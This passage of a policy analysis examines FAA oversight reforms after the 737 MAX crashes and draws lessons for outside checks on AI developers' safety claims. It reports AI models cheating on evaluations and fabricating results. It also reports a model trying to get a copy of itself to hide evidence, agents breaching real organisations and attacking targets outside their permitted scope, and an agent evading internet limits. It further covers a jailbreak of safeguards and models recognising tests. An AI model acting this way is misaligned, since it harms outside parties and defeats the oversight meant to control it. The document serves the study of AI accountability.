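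The penalties are small for a company of Boeing's size. The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million for each knowing violation of the disclosure rules. House investigators found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training, so the maximum fine for one violation would have been no more than the discount on one aircraft. Congress addressed the incentive created by such discounts more directly by barring manufacturers from offering rebates tied to pilot training before the FAA has decided what training to require.

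The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about safety-critical information on a manufacturer's behalf. Congress probably had Boeing's technical pilots in mind. But penalties for lying do little when people are misinformed, as many at Boeing were. The MAX's chief project engineer, for example, did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, so he could not have knowingly concealed it.

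### What the FAA may no longer delegate

The act bars the FAA from delegating findings of compliance for a "critical system design feature", or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or in combination with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Boeing's own hazardous rating would have been enough to bring MCAS under this rule. Before passing the safety documents to Boeing's unit, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The assessment Boeing submitted left that assumption out, so an FAA engineer would have had to ask for it. That request alone might have started the conversation that the FAA and Boeing had only after the Lion Air crash.

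However, the four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance. An engineer in 2016 could have checked Boeing's figure against the guidance, seen that it matched, and approved it. Congress addressed this in a different provision, which requires manufacturers to show that they used realistic response times, supported by test data or other technical evidence and consistent with the views of human factors experts. But that requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations on the subject.

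The rule has other gaps. It doesn't apply to tasks that the FAA considers routine, and an official who believed Boeing's description of MCAS might have thought it was routine. Once the FAA has validated the assumptions, it can delegate the work, and nothing in the rule itself requires the agency to take the work back if the design changes. It would have to rely on the company's duty to report the change.

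A company's assumption about how well pilots will cope with a failure also partly determines the failure's severity rating, and so can affect whether the FAA checks that assumption. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would cope easily with the MCAS failure, it might have rated it as major instead of hazardous. The FAA could then have delegated the review without examining the assumption, unless one of its own engineers disagreed with the rating.

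Elias describes another requirement that would help with this. The act told the FAA to write regulations requiring a company that amends an airliner's type certificate to assess the safety of each significant change and give the agency the data and assumptions it used. The company's documents must also show how the design and the assessment have changed. The certification of MCAS failed on all these points. The regulations were due in December 2022, and the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024.

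### The people who act for the FAA

Boeing used to choose its own unit members under FAA guidelines. Since January 2022, federal law has required the FAA to approve each new member individually at companies that design aircraft, engines or propellers. The agency has 30 days to decide and considers each candidate's technical skill, knowledge of the rules, moral character and any recent enforcement action against them. It can withdraw its approval later.

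The FAA may let a company use a candidate provisionally while it decides. If it then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made. It also had 18 months to check whether existing members at airliner manufacturers met the new standards. Boeing had 1,399 of them in early 2020:

1,399 / 18 ≈ 78 (members to review each month at Boeing alone)

The FAA could check engineers' qualifications at that pace, but it could hardly learn whether they would stand up to their managers. Little evidence suggests that the unit members who dealt with MCAS were unqualified, so better screening would probably have approved the same people. House investigators found that some of them knew about problems with MCAS and did not tell the FAA.

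The act also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and the agency can fine the supervisor personally. The law defines interference narrowly, as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, or giving the member other duties that conflict with the FAA work. The ban on conflicting duties might cover the confusion of roles and some of the extra work that unit members described in Boeing's 2016 survey, but the law would still allow a manager to politely remind an engineer of a deadline every day.

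Unit members must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. The FAA therefore learns of most cases through the company whose managers are accused. It put this reporting process into practice with a policy in September 2022.

A shorter provision may do more good. It says that neither the FAA nor a company may prohibit a unit member from talking to the agency's staff. Boeing's old limits on such conversations would be hard to defend under this rule. One of the members who questioned MCAS inside Boeing might have called an FAA engineer if the company had allowed it. But the law still doesn't require members to make such calls.

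The FAA must also assign advisors to the unit members who make findings at large airliner and engine manufacturers. This restores some of the regular contact that individual designees had with the agency before the ODA. The act requires an audit of each unit at least once every seven years, which is less often than the detailed audits of Boeing's unit that FAA teams were already supposed to carry out every two years.

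Congress also responded to the cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. An engineer working on a certification can now appeal an FAA decision about whether the design complies, and a senior official must answer in writing. Officials must disclose any private discussions of the case with the company during the appeal. The manufacturer has the same right to appeal, though, and neither side can take the result to court. If a major step in the project runs late, it automatically goes to more senior managers at both the agency and the company. That could resolve disputes faster, but it could also make a careful reviewer feel rushed.

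The act bars the FAA from paying its staff bonuses for meeting certification schedules. The ban does not cover manufacturers, whose managers had more to gain from an early approval.

### Rules, money and delays

Congress told the FAA to require safety management systems from manufacturers. *Division V*, from Senator Cantwell's office, points out that the agency had previously failed to do so. Each system must include a code of ethics that puts safety first and a confidential way for employees to report hazards. The manufacturer must send the FAA a summary of these reports at least twice a year.

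The system must use feedback from airlines and pilots to check that design assumptions remain valid. This requirement could have helped after the Lion Air crash, when Boeing had evidence from two flights about how crews responded to MCAS. It would have done little before then, because the MAX had been in service for only 17 months and Boeing had no pilot reports of MCAS failures.

If the FAA had started work on the safety management system rule when Congress told it to, it would have had to finish by early 2023. It issued the rule in April 2024, less than nine months before Congress wanted manufacturers to have their systems in place. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a law passed in May 2024 also addressed how to scale these systems for companies of different sizes.

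The same law made modest changes to the approval of unit members. It extended the funding of $3 million a year, due to end in 2023, until 2028, and cut briefings to Congress from one every 90 days to two a year. The 2020 act had also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit engineers, human factors specialists and other experts. This addressed one of the FAA's weaknesses, since most of the act's other reforms depend on agency staff having time to read what manufacturers submit.

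The inspector general's 2024 audit and his still-open recommendation on the changed product rule show that weaknesses remain. Congress can't easily make an agency supervise well, even though it can set a deadline for a new rule.

### Taking back the airworthiness certificates

While Congress was changing how the FAA approves designs, the agency was taking back some of the work of certifying finished aircraft from Boeing. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of poor production quality, for the 787 in 2022. When the MAX returned to service, the FAA said it would review each newly built aircraft in person before certifying it.

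The remedy matched the problem with the 787 but matched the MAX's less closely, because the MCAS failure was in the design and the FAA took back a power over production. Taking back that power made some sense at the time, since someone had to confirm that each new aircraft had the corrected software and wiring. But Boeing kept its ODA and could continue to make findings about designs.

On January 5, 2024, a panel about the size of a door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines need for an extra emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing.

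According to the FAA's dates, the agency took back Boeing's power to certify new MAX aircraft more than four years before this accident. Boeing delivered the Alaska aircraft just over two months before the accident, so the FAA itself would have certified it under its policy. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) nevertheless lists the loss of Boeing's power to certify new aircraft among the accident's consequences.

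The door plug accident is poor evidence against delegation because the government did the final inspection itself. If a Boeing employee had signed the certificate, critics could reasonably have blamed the conflict of interest. By the final inspection, the door plug was behind the cabin wall, where an inspector was unlikely to see whether it had its bolts. Inspectors on the factory floor would have had a better chance of noticing, and so would anyone who checked the records of who had opened the plug.

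The accident also shows a limit of the act's penalty for aircraft that do not match their approved design. The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million for each such aircraft that it knowingly presents for certification. This penalty would have worked well when Boeing delivered MAX aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, because people at the company knew about the fault and the fines would have grown with every delivery. It is less useful in a case like the accident, where nobody with authority knew that bolts were missing.

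After the accident, the FAA also limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build. It first agreed to raise the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). By the summer of 2026, the limit had risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). A production limit costs the company money every month until the regulator is satisfied, which probably gives managers a stronger reason to improve quality than a single fine would.

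### How Boeing got the power back

The 2020 act let the FAA suspend Boeing's ODA after the expert panel reported in February 2024, and require specific improvements before reinstating it. The agency also had to tell Congress within a year whether Boeing could safely and reliably perform all its delegated functions. In May 2025, the FAA renewed the ODA for three years.

In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. From September 29, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) said that Boeing could resume issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both types from July 20. Over the previous eight months, the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and in its own.

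The FAA's main reason for returning the work is a good one. Its inspectors can now spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, studying trends and checking whether employees feel safe reporting problems. If more of them had been doing this in 2023, they might have noticed that a team had removed the door plug and not replaced the bolts.

### The alternate-week comparison

Alternating the inspectors by week resembled an experiment. If Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's, they should have recorded fewer problems in their weeks. This was a much better test than comparing one year with the next, because Boeing was also increasing monthly production and trying to improve its quality. Both groups worked through those changes, so the changes should not have favoured either group.

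Boeing knew in advance which weeks of the test were its own and that its conduct would decide whether it got its authority back, so its inspectors had a strong reason to be unusually careful. The company might also have been able to influence which aircraft were ready in which week, for example by delaying one with problems. There is no evidence that it did, but random assignment at short notice would have made this difficult.

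The word "comparable" is vague. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, describes the review as a comparison of certification results, and the agency gave little more detail than that. The FAA's announcement includes no counts of aircraft or defects. It does not define a finding, separate serious findings from trivial ones or state how large a difference the agency would have accepted. It also does not explain why the FAA used only eight months of results when the two sides had been alternating for more than nine.

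Even with full data, similar results would show less than they seem to. The number of problems an inspector finds depends on how many there are and what share of them the inspector notices:

findings per aircraft = defects per aircraft × share noticed

The comparison could show that Boeing's inspectors were about as good as the FAA's at finding defects, but not that either group was good enough. If each aircraft had ten defects at the final inspection and both groups noticed half of them, their results would match, but every aircraft would leave the factory with five defects. The two groups also inspected different aircraft, so nobody could tell whether they would have noticed the same defects.

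The numbers were probably too small to say much about serious faults. Suppose Boeing built 40 MAX aircraft a month and every one was part of the comparison. Over eight months, each side would have certified about 160. Now suppose the FAA found a serious defect on 10% of its aircraft and Boeing on only 5%. The standard error of that difference would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90/160 + 0.05 × 0.95/160) ≈ 0.029

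The gap of 5 percentage points would be about 1.7 times the standard error, which statisticians would usually attribute to chance. Boeing could therefore have found half as many serious defects as the FAA, and the results might still have looked comparable. The comparison would be much more informative about minor defects, because there are more of them.

A clean record would not have proved much either. If none of Boeing's 160 aircraft had turned out to have a fault as serious as missing bolts, the 3/n rule would put the highest plausible rate at:

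3/160 ≈ 1.9%, or about 1 aircraft in 53

At 47 aircraft a month, that would still allow almost one such aircraft every month.

The FAA could have learned more by having its inspectors recheck a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had just passed, without seeing Boeing's results. This would have revealed what Boeing missed. The FAA could still do this, and the audits and monitoring it has promised to continue may include something similar.

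None of this shows how well Boeing's unit judges designs. If Boeing and the FAA had alternated weeks in 2018, both would have compared each MAX with a design that included MCAS, and neither would have had a reason to question the software. Their findings could have been comparable until the first crash. Some headlines in July 2026 announced that Boeing could resume "self-certifying" its aircraft, and readers could easily have concluded that the FAA had tested whether the lesson of MCAS had been learned, when it had compared Boeing's findings on individual aircraft with its own.

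A similar test for design findings is possible but harder to run. FAA engineers could pick some of the unit's findings and repeat them from the original evidence. They would have far fewer cases to compare than on a production line, each would take much longer, and they would need to know about any change that Boeing had left out of the documents.

### Withdrawing and restoring trust in AI developers

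The FAA could take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates because it had the capacity to do the work itself. Its inspectors certified every new MAX for nearly five years while Boeing continued to deliver aircraft. The agency has never had that capacity for design findings, and in 2015 it warned that the industry would face unacceptable delays without ODAs. A regulator that delegated safety tests to AI developers would need enough staff and computing power to run at least the most important tests itself, or its threat to withdraw the delegation would not be credible.

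A legislature that lets AI developers assess their own systems would also need to decide in advance what should trigger withdrawal of that authority. US law lets the FAA withdraw delegated authority for any reason, but the agency withdrew Boeing's authority over the MAX only after two crashes. The legislature could name earlier triggers, such as a developer failing to report a material change to a model or an outside test contradicting the developer's safety finding. The regulator could then act before anyone was hurt, and the developer would find it harder to claim that the decision was political.

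An AI regulator could use a better version of the alternate-week comparison to decide when to restore trust. The developer and the regulator could test identical copies of a model at the same time, without seeing each other's results. Two inspectors can't easily certify the same aircraft independently, because faults the first one finds may be repaired before the second arrives. The regulator could publish beforehand how much disagreement it would accept, and count a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm. It could also give the developer's testers a model with a hidden dangerous ability, to see whether they find it.

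Good results would justify returning to a developer only the kind of work the regulator had tested. A developer might show that it reliably checks whether a released model has the promised safeguards, which is similar to checking an aircraft against its design. That would be a reason to let it make those checks alone, but not to let it decide whether the safeguards are strong enough for a more capable model.

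## Whether AI developers' own safety findings have held up under outside checks

Nobody has run anything like the alternate-week comparison on AI developers. But since 2025 outsiders have tested several models that the developers had also assessed, and a series of security incidents in 2026 showed how soon developers noticed problems and told the people affected. The outside testers mostly agreed with the developers' main conclusions but were often much less satisfied with the evidence, and in one important case they could not get a usable measurement.

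### GPT-5.6 Sol and the measurement that failed

METR often describes a model's abilities by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

Seven months later, METR (2026) could not produce a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship. OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbade. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

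| How METR counted detected cheating | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

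It still agreed that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion was probably right, but an outside check that relies on the developer's own numbers adds little to them. METR had also relied on OpenAI's statements when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading.

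OpenAI and METR agreed about Sol's misconduct too. According to R&D World, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this openness reassuring, because a company that catches and reports overt cheating would probably catch something worse. But it said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought only deep access to a company's internal systems could show whether such models were safer or just better at hiding misconduct.

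The difficulty extends beyond Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that publicly released models' abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the model's tools.

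METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises a survey of Anthropic employees. The most sceptical answer they could choose was that the outcome it asked about was unlikely, meaning a probability below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as 16 who put it at 1%, but only the 1% estimates would have supported a finding of very low risk. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

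Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so after follow-up, 15 participants believed the model fell short of the threshold and one participant's view was unknown. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, a company that questions only the employees who gave alarming answers will tend to end up with fewer such answers, even if it doesn't pressure anyone.

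METR also objected that a model could be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's threshold now covers this case, because a dramatic acceleration is enough to cross it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this", and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

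METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March, after reading an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had seen some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed, and it suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the assessment's results. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

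Both reviews therefore confirmed Anthropic's findings partly with evidence that did not exist when the company decided to release the model. That evidence makes the findings more credible, but it is little help in judging whether Anthropic knew enough at the time, just as the MAX's 17 months in service before its first crash were little help in judging whether it should have been certified.

The reviews improved the public record. Anthropic was expected to correct its description of the survey, and METR dropped that criticism from its updated version. But the review of automated research took nine weeks from its official start to publication, three times the gap between two of Anthropic's releases that September.

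### What "consistent" means for Opus 5.5

In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its view that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. That is accurate, but the agreement is limited because METR was not checking the model against that threshold. METR used five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It considered both Opus 5.5's likely effect on Anthropic's research and whether AI had already sped up that research dramatically during the model's development.

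METR did not examine the model's alignment either, so its work is not evidence for the card's separate conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic had used almost the same words about METR's tests of two earlier pairs of models. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it said METR's results were consistent with its own finding that the models were well below its human engineers at AI research. In the same passage, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It cited no outside agreement there on the weapons question, where an independent opinion would have been more useful than on AI research because the judgment was closer.

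### The UK AI Security Institute and GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute has disagreed with developers more openly. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, in the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That assurance came from OpenAI, not the institute. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the public still had no idea whether the safeguards were good enough.

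Its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, are harder to reconcile with the company's findings. OpenAI described Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol and said it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, including those the model might take on its own. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a company simulation of 54,218 tasks flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. If both models faced the same number of tasks, the rates were:

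34/54,218 ≈ 1 in 1,600 (Astra)

73/54,218 ≈ 1 in 740 (Sol)

The institute found the opposite ranking. It placed the models in a simulated network and told them which systems they could attack. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on the makers of software outside those limits, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3%:

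29.2/6.3 ≈ 4.6

Both results can be right. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and given the models a hacking task, whereas the misconduct OpenAI flagged seems to have occurred during ordinary office and software work. A count of completed attacks also depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, which may have been just as willing to leave the permitted area but less able to succeed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra real tasks against current software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company's report, describes large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, although Astra solved none in the top class, "Elite".

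Socket concluded that OpenAI had shown that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but not that it would reliably stay within its limits everywhere. That conclusion seems fair. Customers use Astra with the classifiers on, so the 29.2% figure does not apply to the product they buy. The figure matters more if someone steals the model or finds a way past the classifiers.

The table sets each finding beside the check. OpenAI or Anthropic released every one of these models.

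| Model and developer's finding | Checker and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: very low risk from automated research | METR, with non-public documents | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| GPT-5.5: safeguards block serious cyber misuse | UK AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's safeguards to attack | Found a jailbreak, which OpenAI says it fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: below Critical for self-improvement | METR, with two versions and raw reasoning | Agreed, without a robust measurement |
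| GPT-6 Astra: behaves better than Sol | UK AI Security Institute, with a pre-release model and classifiers off | Found worse behaviour in its own setting |
| Opus 5.5: below the AI research threshold | METR, with 10 business days' access | Consistent, but did not test the threshold |

### Who reported the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested whether developers notice and disclose harm done by their models. Attackers broke into Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

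This weakens the reassurance that METR had drawn from OpenAI's monitoring less than a month earlier. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because METR had been writing mainly about agents that OpenAI's staff used in their work, while the July agents were taking part in an evaluation. METR had also given a more worrying assessment of the industry in its *Progress Report* (2026), which says that agents used inside AI companies that spring plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge.

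In another incident, OpenAI learned in August of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal but did not inform the government until September. A company needs some time to confirm what happened, but in the meantime the government could not look for damage or check whether the weakness was still there.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these incidents itself, but its first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and the earliest breach had gone unreported for about three months. Anthropic may not have noticed the breaches during that time, which would be a failure of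 monitoring rather than candour.

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. METR had accepted "very low" in March, though only for Opus 4.6. Both Anthropic and METR had been more confident than later events justified, or at least than Anthropic thought they justified for its newer models.

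Outside testers have also had accidents. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed "19 distinct instances of unsanctioned action" by Mythos 5 and Sol during a cyber evaluation, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The institute knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI said that Sol was responsible for two of the 19, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but it had also given them live internet access and switched off Sol's cyber classifiers. The incident shows that moving dangerous tests from a developer to a government does not make them safe, and it makes the institute's later simulation of Astra look less far-fetched.

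### When developers found against themselves

OpenAI's actions in August and September 2026 show that it does not always judge its own products leniently. On September 1, it classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

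OpenAI said in September that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

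These decisions are the best evidence that self-assessment can work. OpenAI gave up a finished product in a close race with competitors, whereas Boeing went ahead with the MCAS design even though it had found in its own analysis that a slow response to the system could be catastrophic. The Critical rating is weaker evidence, because customers also learned from it how powerful Astra was, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with safeguards it had itself judged sufficient.

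The August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, when OpenAI had much to lose from another incident. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal tests that outsiders have not been able to examine. That decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad result, but outsiders cannot tell how bad a result has to be before it does.

### Which cases become public

These cases cannot provide an error rate for developers' findings, because the public hears about only some of them. Suppose developers make 100 findings and 20 are wrong. If outside checks become public for half of the correct findings but only a tenth of the wrong ones, the public will see 40 correct findings and 2 wrong ones:

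2/(40 + 2) ≈ 5%

Developers would look four times as reliable as they are. But the bias can also run the other way, because a break-in makes news and a correct finding usually does not. If the public learns of half the wrong findings and only a twentieth of the correct ones, it will see 10 wrong and 4 correct:

10/(10 + 4) ≈ 71%

Tests arranged with developers probably suffer more from the first bias, and press reports of incidents from the second. Combining the two kinds of case would not cancel the errors, since nobody knows how large either error is.

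Developers also influence who checks their findings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, of which 12 were produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test American models without permission once they are on sale, but by then the developer has already decided to release them, and METR has only the access that customers have.

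The terms of an outside check can matter as much as who does it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its employee survey, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. That protection is useful and easy to provide. Most arrangements are less visible, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings.

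Developers could reduce the problem by announcing every outside check before it starts, along with its scope and the date for publishing the result. Readers could then count the checks that never produced a report. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

### Who could compel the evidence

Many of the important facts about the MAX became public through subpoenas and accident inquiries, not because Boeing chose to release them. Flight recorders showed what MCAS had done on both flights, and Boeing's internal records revealed the 10-second simulator test and the 2013 decision to play down the software. If outsiders had seen only what Boeing agreed to release, the two accidents might have been blamed on foreign crews mishandling a familiar fault.

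AI has no accident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. The closest thing to an accident inquiry so far is the short visit METR's staff made to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR needed OpenAI's permission for the visit, and the UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent.

Several American bodies can demand evidence. Congress can issue subpoenas, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers by September, Reuters reported. Either could obtain internal documents, as investigators did at Boeing. But politicians choose which scandals to pursue and the commission looks for legal violations, whereas an accident investigator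 has to explain causes even when nobody broke a rule.

The European Commission's AI Office is the strongest existing candidate for investigator because it has the legal power to demand evidence, but it is also the regulator. If it had overlooked a warning in a developer's report, it would be investigating its own mistake. US aviation avoids this conflict by keeping accident investigators separate from the FAA.

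A new board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board would fit the role better. It would need the legal power to obtain activity logs, internal messages and copies of the models involved, and developers would have to preserve them, as airlines must preserve flight recorders. Developers would also need to be under a strict duty to report incidents, because these can go unnoticed in a way that an airliner crash does not. The Australian government did not know for months that anyone had broken into its portal.
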